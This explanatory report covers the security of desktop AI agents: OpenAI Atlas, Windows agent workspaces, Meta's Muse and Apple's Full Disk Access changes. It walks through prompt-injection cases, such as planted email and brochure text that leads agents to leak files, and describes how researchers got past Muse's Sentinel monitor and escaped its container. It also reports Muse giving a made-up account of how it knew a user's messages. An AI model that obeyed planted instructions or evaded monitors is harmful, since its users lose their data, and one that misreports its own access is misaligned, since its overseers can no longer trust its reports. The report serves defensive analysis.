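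Neither control would probably have helped against Pliny's page. An agent doesn't need to be logged in to click a button, and the link would still be on the clipboard when the user returned to their own accounts. A user who watched the whole task would have seen the click but not its effect on the clipboard.

Two months later, OpenAI described its defences more fully in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). The company had built an automated attacker, a language model that looks for planted text that could mislead the browser agent. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and learns from those that succeed.

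OpenAI's attacker drafts a piece of planted text and sends it to a simulator. The simulator predicts how the agent would behave in response and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker studies the record, revises the text and repeats this several times before settling on a final version. Outside attackers can't see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI expects its own attacker to find weaknesses before they do.

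According to OpenAI, the system found attacks that led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, including strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. In one example, the attacker placed an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, treated its contents as instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

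OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks it was failing to resist and released the new version to all Atlas users. It also used the records to improve other parts of the system, such as monitoring and the safety instructions in the model's context. The post doesn't include attack success rates from before and after the update, so it is hard to say how much safer Atlas became. OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams against people.

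The December post doesn't mention the clipboard. The training it describes teaches a model to ignore instructions that it reads, but Pliny's page had worked without any instructions. The October clipboard change was probably more useful against that attack than the retraining.

OpenAI also advised users to choose logged-out mode when a task doesn't need their accounts, to read confirmation requests carefully and to give the agent narrow tasks. It gave "Review my emails and take whatever action is needed" as an example of a request to avoid, because that much freedom makes it easier for planted text to influence the agent.

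### What had changed by late 2026

Atlas lasted less than a year. OpenAI set August 9, 2026 as the day it would stop working. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) called the move a reshuffle more than a retreat from browsing.

The desktop app has a built-in browser that keeps its data separate from the user's Chrome profile. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT asks before using a new website unless the user has allowed that site or chosen a more permissive setting. The agent can now download files, which it could not do in Atlas at launch.

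That guide doesn't mention the clipboard, so it isn't clear whether the protection from October 2025 was kept after the move. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex in-app browser X composer repeatedly fails with clipboard/editor state*, a user of the Codex desktop app quotes an error message about a missing "virtual clipboard". This suggests that the app's browser gives the agent a separate clipboard, and so that the protection may still be there, but an error message in a user's complaint is weak evidence for a security boundary.

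OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* recommends the extension for sites where Codex needs the user's signed-in sessions, such as Gmail, and the app's own browser for public pages that don't require signing in. Following that advice would keep the agent out of the browser with the user's accounts when it visits unfamiliar sites. It would also keep those sites away from the user's clipboard if the app's browser has a separate clipboard, as the forum post hints.

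The 2025 test used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it can't show how Anthropic's newer models would react to the same page. The risk also depends on the agent program. The danger in the test came from moving text between two apps, and Claude Code asks for approval app by app. A user who approved only the browser would leave Claude with no terminal window to paste into. Approving both, as a programmer easily might, removes that protection, and it never covers commands that Claude Code runs directly.

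### Demonstrations, and the question of real attacks

In both demonstrations, the testers controlled the websites, and neither Embrace The Red nor the press accounts of Pliny's video report a victim. The demonstrations show that the attacks were possible against particular versions of the two products, but not how often they would succeed. Measuring that would require counting successes over many attempts.

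Microsoft's 2026 data come closest to evidence of real attacks. In an analysis from May 2026, AI browsers were the first route of infection in incidents involving 57 malware families. More than 40% of the organisations in Microsoft's data used such browsers daily. But people also use AI browsers to visit sites and download files themselves, and Microsoft doesn't say that a page misled an agent in these incidents or that the clipboard was involved.

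The large ClickFix campaign against Mac users seems to have targeted people rather than AI agents. Its pages checked each visitor's browser and graphics hardware and showed the fraud mainly to visitors that appeared to be using a real Mac. Automated browsers that failed the check got a harmless decoy. The check was probably meant to hide the fraud from security scanners, but criminals targeting agents would have had a reason to let more automated visitors through.

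These accounts include no confirmed case of a criminal using the clipboard against an AI agent. Such a case could also be hard to recognise, because a command that an agent pastes into a terminal normally runs under the user's account. An investigator who found the command afterwards might reasonably conclude that the user had fallen for ClickFix.

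## Windows: a separate workspace and a fixed set of folders for AI agents

When an agent works under its user's account, the computer's records don't easily show which of the two took an action. Microsoft's design for Windows 11 gives each agent its own account, much as if another person were using the same PC. Windows can then apply separate rules to the agent and record its actions separately.

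Microsoft announced the design on October 16, 2025, together with Copilot Actions, a computer-use agent that works on local files by clicking, typing and scrolling in ordinary apps. Microsoft began releasing Copilot Actions to Windows Insiders, who test early versions of Windows, on November 17, according to the company's *Copilot on Windows* (2025).

### The account and the session

A switch in Settings labelled "Experimental agentic features" lets Windows create the agent accounts and the agent workspace, a separate area in which the agents run. The switch itself adds no AI. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) explains that the switch is off by default and only an administrator can turn it on, but it then applies to everyone who uses the PC.

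Each agent gets a standard account without administrator rights. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) compares giving this account access to a file with sharing the file with a relative or coworker who uses the same PC. Windows already handles such sharing through access control lists, which specify which accounts can read or change each file or folder. If an agent's account has no right to a folder, Windows blocks access regardless of the model's output. Microsoft also requires a trusted source to sign any agent that integrates with Windows, so that Microsoft can block agents that turn out to be harmful.

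In the preview, the workspace runs in a separate Windows session, the same mechanism that lets two people stay signed in to one computer. The agent opens apps on its own desktop while the user keeps working. A user who tries to shut down the PC during a Copilot Actions conversation may get a warning that someone else is still using it, which Microsoft lists as a known issue.

Microsoft says a session is more efficient for common operations than a full virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. But a session is less isolated. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Agent feature* (2025) compares the workspace with Windows Sandbox, a tool that uses a virtual machine. Windows Sandbox cannot access the user's personal files and deletes everything inside it when it closes, while an agent in the workspace can work on the user's real documents, and its changes remain.

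### Six folders, and what stays outside

An agent in the workspace can request read and write access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Moving one of these folders to another drive doesn't prevent access, because Windows tracks the new location.

The agent has only limited access to the rest of the user's profile, where browsers and other programs usually keep settings and saved logins. In its October post, Microsoft said Copilot Actions needed the user's authorization to access data outside the preview's approved folders.

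By default, an agent can use any app that is available to all users of the PC and open any folder that all signed-in accounts can open, such as the public user profiles. An administrator can instead install apps for particular users or agents. A folder shared with everyone on a family computer may therefore be open to an agent that has not requested access.

These limits protect the system and other programs better than they protect personal files. Many people keep tax returns and passport scans in Documents and family photographs in Pictures, while files from strangers arrive in Downloads. A single grant therefore gives the agent access to files an attacker might want to steal, as well as files where an attacker might have planted instructions.

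### The 2025 dispute over consent

Microsoft warned about planted instructions when it announced the design. It calls this cross-prompt injection and says malicious content in a document or an app's interface can override an agent's instructions, "leading to unintended actions like data exfiltration or malware installation." Data exfiltration means sending data out without permission. An earlier version of the support page, quoted in *System Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11*, recommended that users turn on the feature only if they understood the security implications. The version updated in December asks users to read and understand them.

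On November 18, 2025, the day after Copilot Actions began rolling out, Windows Latest called the workspace a potential security disaster, objecting that turning on the setting gave agents read and write access to personal folders by default. The support page also said that Windows granted this access when the setting was on, and it listed no way to limit the access other than turning off the whole feature.

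The immediate danger was small because the feature was off by default and available only in test versions of Windows, and when Windows Latest tried the workspace on its own PC, it didn't work yet. But the criticism of the design was sound. An administrator who wanted to try one agent had to grant access to six folders, and that decision also applied to everyone else on the PC.

Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Agents Malware* (2025) asked why Microsoft was testing agents in Windows at all if they were risky enough to need separate accounts, isolated sessions and tamper-evident logs. Microsoft could reasonably answer that people already run agents under their own accounts, with fewer limits. Tiwari and Whittaker, two leaders of the messaging service Signal, argued in their December 2025 talk *AI Agent, AI Spy* that building agents into operating systems gives control to the companies that develop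 them, at the expense of users and app developers. A separate account doesn't address that objection, because Microsoft still decides how the account works.

Microsoft updated the support page on December 5, after Windows Latest asked it for a statement. By default, Windows now asks the user for consent when an agent requests files in the six folders. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025) describes this both as a clarification and as a new step. The software itself probably changed, since the consent choices require a newer test version of Windows than the one Windows Latest examined in November.

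### The choices a user now has

| Control | What it covers | Choices |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Experimental agentic features | Agent accounts and workspaces for every user of the PC | On or off; an administrator must turn it on |
| Files, on each agent's settings page | All six folders together, for that agent | "Allow Always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" |
| Agent connectors, on the same page | One connector at a time, for that agent | Always allow, ask each time or never allow |

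The file choices require Windows build 26100.7344 or later for version 24H2, or 26200.7344 or later for version 25H2. A user could let Researcher, one of Microsoft's agents, open the folders whenever it needs them and make Copilot ask every time. But the user can't give Researcher access to only the Documents folder. TechRadar's *Microsoft explains how Windows 11's AI agents will get access* also criticizes this limit and notes that Microsoft might still add separate choices for each folder.

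When Windows Latest examined the consent window, the window offered "Not now", whereas the agent's page in Settings has "Never allow". Someone who wants to refuse permanently may therefore have to find that page.

Agent connectors let an agent use an app or a system tool without clicking through its interface. Microsoft's first examples were File Explorer, for finding and organising files, and System Settings. By default, connectors registered with Windows also run in the workspace, and Windows prompts the user for permission before an agent uses them.

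The file-access options fall short of Microsoft's principles, which call for agent privileges to be "granular, specific and time bound." A grant that covers six folders isn't very granular, and "Allow Always" has no end date. "Ask every time" comes closer to a permission limited to one task, although Microsoft doesn't specify how long one approval lasts. Users also see the same broad request each time, which is likely to cause permission fatigue.

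### Whether the agent shares the clipboard

The support page doesn't mention the clipboard. Six months later, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) said that Windows sessions separate an agent from the user's desktop, input devices and clipboard. The agent workspace runs in a separate session, so an agent there should not be able to read what the user copies or change what the user pastes next.

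Like the separate clipboard that OpenAI gave the Atlas agent, this would protect the user's next paste but wouldn't stop an agent from pasting a planted command into a terminal in its own session. In the workspace, though, the command would run with the agent's rights instead of the user's.

Users can take over the agent's desktop, but neither Microsoft page explains what happens to copied text when they do. Text can also reach the user through a document the agent saves in one of the shared folders.

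Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes agents that run outside the workspace, in the user's own session, where Windows labels their processes and filters their access to files and networks. These agents aren't separated from the user's clipboard by a different session, so a developer would have to restrict clipboard access in some other way.

### Following one planted instruction

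Suppose a user downloads a supplier's brochure and asks Copilot Actions to summarise it. The brochure contains planted instructions for the agent to find the user's tax return and upload it to a website.

The first chance to stop the attack comes before the model reads the file. Microsoft says Defender, the antivirus program in Windows, offers real-time protection against prompt injection. The company's post doesn't include an attack success rate, so it is unclear how often a file like this brochure would get through.

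Windows then asks whether Copilot may use the six folders. "Never allow" would keep the agent from reading the brochure in Downloads, but it would also prevent the summary the user just asked for, so the user will probably allow access. If the user has already chosen "Allow Always", Windows doesn't ask.

Once the agent opens the brochure, the separate account and session do not affect how the model interprets the planted text. Any protection then has to come from the model's training or from checks in the agent program.

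If the model obeys, it looks for the tax return. Windows lets the agent open Documents because the user's consent covered both that folder and Downloads. Permission for Downloads alone would have stopped the attack at this point. The existing design would stop it only if the tax return were in a folder that the agent's account couldn't open.

The agent still has to send the file. It has its own account, so it shouldn't automatically have the user's browser sessions, but it may not need them to upload a file to a stranger's website. Microsoft's descriptions of the workspace don't mention a limit on which sites an agent can contact. Copilot Actions "may request additional user approval" for sensitive actions, and the user can watch the task and intervene. These safeguards may not stop the upload, especially since the workspace is meant to let the agent work in the background.

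The design would protect better against a planted instruction to read passwords that a browser stores elsewhere in the user's profile, because the agent's account has no general access there. The limits of a standard account would restrict attempts to change system-wide settings. But an instruction to delete photographs could succeed, because consent to the six folders includes permission to write to them.

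Afterwards, the separate account would help an investigator see that the agent had opened the tax return. Microsoft wants agents to produce activity logs that Windows can verify with a tamper-evident record. Such a record could clear the user of suspicion, but it wouldn't recover the file. It also wouldn't necessarily identify the brochure as the source of the instruction, because Windows would record an authorised agent opening a permitted file.

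### Broader containment in 2026

Microsoft has since extended the approach to other companies' agents. In June 2026 it announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which lets developers choose how strictly Windows contains an agent or the code it generates. One option, process isolation, restricts a program within the user's environment. Another, session isolation, gives the agent a separate account and session, as the agent workspace does. Microsoft also planned small virtual machines for riskier work, citing research on language models' growing ability to escape from sandboxes.

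Microsoft made MXC generally available on October 7, 2026. The announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent that updates a website. The agent can read and change the site's code, but it can only read the live server's settings. Windows blocks any attempt by the agent to change those settings, even if that would be the fastest way to finish. The agent can't loosen these rules.

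These rules can be much narrower than consent to access six folders. In the brochure example, a rule could allow the agent to read one file and nothing else. But developers and IT administrators write the rules, so home users depend on an agent's developer to choose good ones.

Some parts may also have been unfinished at general availability. Microsoft said the first release of session isolation would support only non-interactive sessions, which probably excludes agents that need to click through apps on a desktop. In June, Microsoft's list of MXC features on the code-sharing site GitHub included clipboard controls. It listed host filtering, which limits the servers a program may contact, as not yet supported on Windows. Session isolation required a newer, Insider version of Windows, while process isolation worked on version 24H2. Some of this may have changed by October. Millward (2026),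 in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reported that controls for managing MXC through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service for organisations, were coming "soon".

Microsoft has continued to add agents to Windows. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft adds AI agent support to Windows 11* describes agent support in the taskbar and search, off by default and rolling out from April 2026. Chen (2026) reports in *Microsoft Copilot Gets File and App Control in Windows* that an October update lets Copilot access files and act across the system on Copilot+ PCs, Microsoft's category of computers with extra hardware for AI. Millward describes the "hybrid intelligence" behind these functions as an experimental preview. According to TecStudio's *Copilot do Windows 11 vai organizar arquivos locais após autorização do usuário* (2026), Microsoft demonstrated Copilot in November organising, renaming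 and moving local files after the user authorised it. It isn't yet clear whether these newer functions will keep the six-folder consent or use a narrower one.

The faults Microsoft lists for the workspace preview are mostly inconveniences. For example, Windows doesn't sleep while a Copilot conversation is active, and Microsoft advises closing the conversation. On some company PCs, management profiles for agent accounts remain after the agent has finished. Microsoft says it is working on a fix.

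A more serious flaw, EchoLeak, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, a different product that works with an organisation's email and documents. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that an attacker could send an ordinary-looking email with hidden instructions. Copilot would read the email while scanning the user's mail in the background, follow the instructions, extract sensitive data from internal files and hide where the instructions had come from. The user didn't have to click anything. A separate Windows account would not by itself prevent such an attack, because Copilot already had permission to read both the attacker's email and the internal files.

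## Meta's Muse on the Mac: one assistant with access to messages, files and a linked phone

Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, works inside the user's own account on a Mac, with whatever access the user grants it, whereas Microsoft's agent workspace gives an agent a separate account. Meta launched Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026, and added the Mac version on September 17. Four days later a security researcher published a way to take it over, and by the end of the month a journalist had alleged that it read private messages without permission. In November a security company showed that a malicious web page could be used to break into the cloud machine behind Muse.

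### What Muse can reach, and what the user has to grant

Muse runs in Meta's cloud, where each user's agent has its own virtual machine. *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reports that the agent can send emails, book travel, fill out forms and make purchases for its user. It can also write its own connectors to online services that allow access by other programs. When Columbus linked it to a Google spreadsheet, Muse added a row in nine seconds.

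The Mac app extends this to the user's computer. With permission, it can use local files, Messages, Notes and Calendar. A TechCrunch report quoted in *Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (Tsai, 2026) also lists Mail. The app keeps running after the user closes its window.

In *I'll Wait*, Gruber (2026) writes that Muse's iPhone app has to be sandboxed, whereas its Mac app can operate the whole computer. People have to download the Mac version from the web because Apple either bars such apps from the Mac App Store or admits them only with special rights that are hard to get. Gruber was trying the iPhone version but would not run Muse on a personal Mac, for the same reason that Gruber wouldn't let a stranger use that computer.

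According to Meta, Muse can read text messages on the Mac only if the user gives the app Full Disk Access in macOS and switches on the Messages connector in Muse. macOS enforces only the first requirement, because the second is a setting in Meta's own software.

An app can't give itself Full Disk Access, and macOS has no standard prompt for requesting it. The developer Jeff Johnson recorded what happens when someone first opens Muse on a virtual Mac. *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his account, in which the app can only open the right page of System Settings and the user then has to turn on the permission by hand.

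Someone who grants Full Disk Access so that Muse can search their mail also gives the app access to the Messages database. After that, only Meta's own switch prevents Muse from accessing Messages.

A user can also sign in to the same Muse account on several devices. The Muse app on a linked iPhone has its own permissions, such as location and Bluetooth, which the user may have granted for a different purpose weeks before installing the Mac app.

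### The messages that Jason Aten had declined to share

In September 2026 Jason Aten, a contributing editor at the business magazine *Inc.*, posted screenshots in which Muse asked about a conversation he was having in Apple's Messages app. Aten said Muse had no access to those messages. Asked how it knew about them, Muse answered, "I saw the notification previews, not your message history." According to The Verge, quoted by Tsai, Muse had no good answer when Aten asked how it was getting the previews.

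Aten then went further in *Inc.*, claiming that Muse had accessed the Messages database and uploaded it without permission. *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026) quotes the main points from Aten's two articles. Aten "had explicitly declined to connect Messages", but later found that Muse's settings showed Messages as enabled.

Some coverage treated this as settled. AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) hedges in its headline, but its summary states as fact that Muse was stealing past and present messages and uploading them to Meta's cloud.

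Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, denied this on X, writing that the Messages feature is optional and that Muse cannot read message contents unless both Full Disk Access and the Messages connector are on. His statement explains how the app is supposed to work, but it doesn't show which settings were on when Muse asked about Aten's conversation. *Журналіст припустив, що Muse читає особисті повідомлення користувача без дозволу* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report, argues that Meta should have contacted Aten to find out what had happened instead of only issuing a denial.

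Two developers tested the part of Stone's answer that depends on Apple. Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, added test code to Micro.blog for Mac, which, like Muse, runs outside the sandbox. The code tried to read the Messages database on Reece's own computer, and macOS blocked it because the app didn't have Full Disk Access. Reece also tried to reach the database by controlling another app that had that permission. macOS then showed a consent prompt, which Reece thinks Aten would have noticed.

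Johnson, who had recorded the app's first run, concluded that if Muse uploaded the database, Aten must have granted it Full Disk Access at some point. Without that access, Johnson reasoned, Muse would have needed a previously unknown security flaw in macOS.

Aten's second article makes the sequence of events harder to follow. Heer reads it as implying that Aten turned Full Disk Access on and later off, and that Muse could still read Messages data afterwards. That could point to a fault in macOS, though Heer stresses that the account is confusing. A simpler possibility is that Muse copied messages to Meta's cloud while the permission was on, and turning it off would not have deleted the copy. This wouldn't explain any access to messages that arrived later.

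The tests also don't cover screen recording. Reece and Johnson looked at access to the Messages database, but an app with permission to record the screen could read a displayed message without that access.

It is therefore very unlikely that Muse read the stored messages without ever having Full Disk Access. Tsai suggests that Muse asked Aten to turn it on, and that Aten either forgot doing so or didn't understand what it allowed. That seems the most plausible reading. As Tsai notes, users learn about this permission mostly from the app's own instructions, not from standard text written by Apple, and many apps ask for it. (Apple has since announced tighter controls on Full Disk Access, which Heer takes to be a response to Aten's claim.)

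But that doesn't explain Aten's other claim, that the Messages connector was on after Aten had declined it. macOS doesn't control that switch, so tests of macOS can't show whether Aten turned it on by mistake, Meta's software turned it on, or the settings page displayed it wrongly. Muse gives each user a record of the agent's actions, which might help, but accounts of the dispute don't cite an entry from it.

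If Aten did grant Full Disk Access and decline the narrower connector request, the refusal depended entirely on Meta's software, because macOS could enforce only the decision about Full Disk Access.

Muse's explanation made the matter harder to sort out. Reece says Muse clearly made up its first answer, about the notification previews. A language model asked how it learned something can give a plausible answer without checking which permissions the app has. System Settings and the assistant's list of connectors are more reliable guides to what an assistant can read than its own answers. Aten found the enabled connector in the settings.

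In November, Meta employees posted concerns that Muse could be mixing up conversations between different accounts, according to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). That would be a different fault from the one Aten described, and the employees' concerns don't establish that it happened.

### Wardle's flaw: malware that gives orders to Muse

On September 21, Patrick Wardle, a Mac security researcher formerly at NASA and the NSA, published a working demonstration of an attack on the Muse Mac app. The attacker had to be able to run a program on the Mac as the logged-in user. According to The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting* (2026), the program needed no extra permissions, such as access to the microphone or protected files.

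The weakness was an undocumented setting that determined where the app sent the user's dictation. Any program running under the user's account could change it. If an attacker's program changed it, the app sent the recording and text of the user's next dictated request to that program instead of to Meta. The app also sent its token, a piece of data that proves the user has signed in.

Wardle showed that from there an attacker could read what the user had dictated and add instructions that Muse trusted and carried out. With the token, the attacker could also use the victim's Muse account directly to read past chats and give the assistant orders.

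The added instructions have the same effect as prompt injection, but a model is even less likely to ignore them. A model trained to treat outside text with caution may ignore instructions planted in an email, but Wardle's additions arrived as part of the user's own request, so nothing marked them as coming from someone else.

Wardle also used the token to make the Muse app on a linked iPhone report the phone's exact location, scan for nearby Bluetooth devices and list the smart-home commands it could send. The iPhone, like the Mac, was Wardle's own, and Columbus reports that it was in Barcelona. In these tests, Muse drafted messages but didn't send them on its own.

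The Muse app stayed inside the iPhone's sandbox and used permissions that the phone's owner had granted, so there was nothing for iOS to block. The command had come through the Muse account, and iOS doesn't check who sends commands through that account.

The Hacker News also says that Muse itself sent the token out, so the attack didn't defeat the macOS protection that keeps one app from reading another's saved passwords and tokens. It adds that the attack didn't show a breach of Meta's cloud system.

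Wardle published the flaw without first telling Meta, in order to alert users and because public disclosure often gets such bugs fixed fastest. Within a day, Meta removed the setting from the version of the app it distributes, and Wardle confirmed the patch on September 22. The change stops attackers from redirecting dictation this way, but it would not by itself cancel a token that someone had already captured.

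David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, called the flaw a local privilege escalation, not a remote exploit, meaning that a program already on the computer could use it to gain more access, but an outsider couldn't use it to get in. That is accurate, but Wardle pointed out that an outsider could gain initial access with ClickFix, a scam that persuades people to paste and run a command themselves.

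macOS permissions are meant to restrain programs already on the computer. Malware normally needs the user's consent to use the microphone or read protected data, but malware that controls Muse can use the consent the user has already given to Muse. Wardle warned that security software may not detect this, since the activity comes from an ordinary signed app, and urged people not to install Muse.

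Meta was adding clearer warnings to Muse by September 26, after an outside researcher flagged a flaw, according to The News International's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (2026). Warnings may persuade some people to grant less access, but they would not have helped anyone notice that their dictation was going to the wrong place.

### The web page that broke into the cloud machine

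On November 20 the security company NebuSec published a different attack, on the cloud system. It started with a malicious web page, and the attacker didn't need a program on the user's computer.

Meta had designed that system assuming that someone might turn the agent against its user. The agent runs in a container that closes it off from the rest of each user's virtual machine. The login credentials for the user's connected accounts are stored outside the container, where a control program called Sentinel also runs. Sentinel checks what the agent sends out and asks the user for approval when necessary. It also adds the real credentials as a request leaves, so the agent never holds them.

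NebuSec got past these protections by exploiting three flaws in sequence, according to KIberblick's *Meta Muse* (2026), a German report for IT professionals. The first was in a browser built into Muse for secondary tasks such as converting web pages to PDFs. When this browser processed the malicious page, the page could run its own code inside the container.

The second flaw was in Sentinel, which misclassified certain outgoing requests. NebuSec could therefore send the user's conversation history and stored memories to an outside server without triggering an approval prompt. NebuSec could also alter the history and memories.

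The third flaw was in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which the container shares with the rest of the virtual machine. The researchers used this flaw to escape the container and take full control of the virtual machine, including the stored credentials, the saved files and Sentinel.

The attack worked only if Muse opened the malicious page while the flaws were unpatched. NebuSec did not reach other users' machines or the shared server they ran on, and the published accounts do not describe any access to a user's Mac. But a conversation with Muse could easily include something it had found on the Mac, such as a summary of a text message, and the attack would have exposed that along with the rest of the conversation.

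The break-in came through the browser, as KIberblick stresses, and did not involve planted instructions. Once the browser was processing the page, even a model that refused every planted instruction would have been no safer. A user might not be able to tell the two kinds of attack apart, since in both the agent visits a page and private data leaves. Because these were ordinary software flaws, Meta could patch them.

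NebuSec reported the flaws to the Muse team and says Meta fixed all of them before publication. Meta has not publicly confirmed the fixes or commented on the research, according to The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026).

It is less clear whether anyone else found the flaws first. KIberblick reports, citing NebuSec, that no real users were affected. The Hacker News notes that NebuSec's write-up doesn't address whether anyone accessed user data before the repair. Both reports can be true if NebuSec meant only that its own tests involved no real users.

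NebuSec also says that each of Muse's protections worked as designed, which is hard to reconcile with Sentinel letting private conversations out unless the design was at fault. KIberblick gives a more useful explanation, which is that the researchers broke each layer separately and no layer made up for the failure of the one before it. Sentinel was also in the same virtual machine as the container, so whoever controlled the machine controlled Sentinel too. A check outside the machine would have been harder to get around.

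### An attacker inherits the assistant's grants

Wardle and NebuSec attacked different parts of Muse, but both attacks exploited the access it already had. macOS, iOS and online services check what Muse is allowed to do, but they generally can't distinguish the user's instructions from an attacker's. An attacker who controls Muse can therefore use every permission the user has given it.

| What the user gave Muse | What an attacker in control of Muse could get | Basis |
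| :- | :- | :- |
| Conversations and memories | Past chats, including anything personal in them | Wardle read chat history; NebuSec extracted and altered history and memories |
| Linked online accounts | The credentials stored for those accounts | NebuSec reached the store |
| Location and Bluetooth on an iPhone | The phone's position and a list of nearby devices | Wardle obtained both |
| Smart-home controls | The commands Muse can send | Wardle listed them |
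| Messages, mail and files on the Mac | Whatever Muse may read or change there | Follows from the control Wardle gained |

The harm therefore depends heavily on what access the user had allowed before the attack. The malware needed to exploit the flaw Wardle described would have been just as simple however much access Muse had. But a Mac user who had given Muse few permissions and linked no phone would have had much less to lose than one who had granted Full Disk Access and also signed in on an iPhone.

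Permissions also accumulate. A user may allow location access on the phone to find a restaurant, connect an email account to book a trip, and later let the Mac app search some documents. Each choice is reasonable for its task, but an attacker who takes over the account gets all of that access. If each permission lasted only as long as its task, most of the access would already have ended.

Users therefore need to know which permissions are switched on. In Aten's case there was no known attacker, but Aten and Meta disagreed about whether Muse had been allowed to read Messages. A user who is unsure what Muse can read can't know what access an attacker would inherit.

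KIberblick advises developers to let an agent keep only credentials that expire quickly, carry few rights and cover only the accounts it needs. These limits wouldn't prevent a takeover, but they would reduce what an attacker could get from one. Requiring a person to approve sensitive actions helps as long as the attacker can't get around the approval step. NebuSec got private chats past this step because Sentinel misclassified the outgoing requests.

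An attacker may also inherit access to an employer's services. Columbus notes that employees can connect work email or other company services to Muse themselves. Some connections use OAuth, a standard way for one service to grant another limited access, and companies can monitor those grants. But an employee can also give Muse an API key, a secret code that lets a program use a service, which creates no OAuth grant to monitor. Security staff would then have to look for the connection in the service's own logs. Columbus found no central console in Muse where an employer could check what its staff had connected.

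Other companies' assistants carry the same risk. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) describes how researchers used a single browser extension to hijack AI features in five products, including Claude. In some demonstrations, they could access files, sensors and browser data.

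## Apple's plan to restrict Full Disk Access, and the dispute over who may have it

Few of the permissions an attacker could inherit from an assistant on a Mac expose as much data as Full Disk Access. On October 2, 2026, soon after a journalist alleged that Meta's Muse had read private messages, Apple told developers it would make this permission harder for users to grant. The dispute that followed was partly about whether users understand the permission, and partly about Apple's own assistant, Siri, which doesn't need it.

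### What the permission bypasses

macOS normally requires consent for each category of private data. MacRumors' *Apple Details Upcoming Privacy and Security Protections in macOS Mojave* (2018) lists the ones Apple announced that year. They include the mail database, message history, Safari data, and backups of the Mac and of connected devices. Backups belong on the list because a copy of someone's messages is as revealing as the original.

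Full Disk Access removes most of these protections. Apple says this is to let backup apps work properly, since they need to copy the protected folders too. According to Apple's *If an app asks for Full Disk Access*, an app with this permission can read, change, delete and export all the files on the Mac without asking. That includes data from other user accounts, so one person's consent can expose the files of everyone who uses the Mac. Apple also warns that the app can browse websites as the user, presumably because the files that keep a browser signed in are also on the disk.

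An attacker with Full Disk Access could once change the database where macOS stores each user's privacy choices. A post quoted in Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* says Apple closed this route in macOS 27 (Golden Gate) by moving the database. The post adds that macOS 27 protects the data folders of apps outside the sandbox only if they are on a list Apple chose. It reports that Terminal could not access Firefox's folder, but a password manager's folder was unprotected.

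### Why iPhone habits mislead Mac users

On an iPhone, Muse can't read a user's email or their iMessage and WhatsApp conversations, even if the user agrees to everything it asks for, because Apple offers no permission that would let an outside app do so. Gruber (2026), in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*, argues that many people expect the same protection on the Mac and click OK to every request because they assume Apple wouldn't let them allow anything truly dangerous.

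Gruber estimates that there are around 150 million Mac users and thinks most of them have little technical knowledge. Widespread misunderstanding is therefore plausible, but it's unclear how many people granted access they didn't want. Gruber didn't know, and asked Apple Store employees to write in if they were seeing more complaints.

The iPhone's limit also restricts what an assistant can do on the phone. Moren (2026), in *Apple is changing Full Disk Access in macOS*, compares giving an agent Full Disk Access on a Mac to giving it power of attorney. The agent can act for the user, who may only learn afterwards what it did.

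### The October notice

In its notice "Updates to Full Disk Access in macOS", Apple named no company but accused some developers of exposing users' files, mail, messages and browsing history "without users’ full knowledge and understanding." It added that communication apps with this access can also compromise the privacy of the people their users write to. Apple expected the risks to grow as AI agents become more capable, and promised that users would be able to grant the permission only through "very explicit user action."

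Apple didn't say what the new controls would be or when they would arrive. Heer thought they might be just a sterner dialog, but doubted that Apple would announce so small a change in advance. Heer was also uneasy that Apple mentioned only backup apps as a reason to grant the permission. John Voorhees of MacStories had pointed out that the permission has uses well beyond backups, and Heer had granted it to disk utilities, the design app Sketch and Terminal. Moren's list included a text editor.

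Gruber had a similar worry. Some of Gruber's apps couldn't work properly without Full Disk Access, and having to authorise each action by hand would severely hamper them. Gruber hoped Apple would let experts accept a frightening warning and then carry on as before.

### What Apple has built since

Apple came close to restricting Full Disk Access. It added the new controls to the second beta of macOS 27.3 on November 16, and by December 8 the update had reached the release-candidate stage, normally the last before general release.

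Tsai (2026) describes the new steps in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*. When a user adds an app to the Full Disk Access list, the default button is now "Choose Folders", which limits the app to the protected folders the user picks. To grant full access, the user has to click "Bypass System Protections", click a separate red button for each kind of access, turn on the permission, enter a password and confirm the change. Backup developers can apply to Apple for an exemption that keeps the old procedure for new users.

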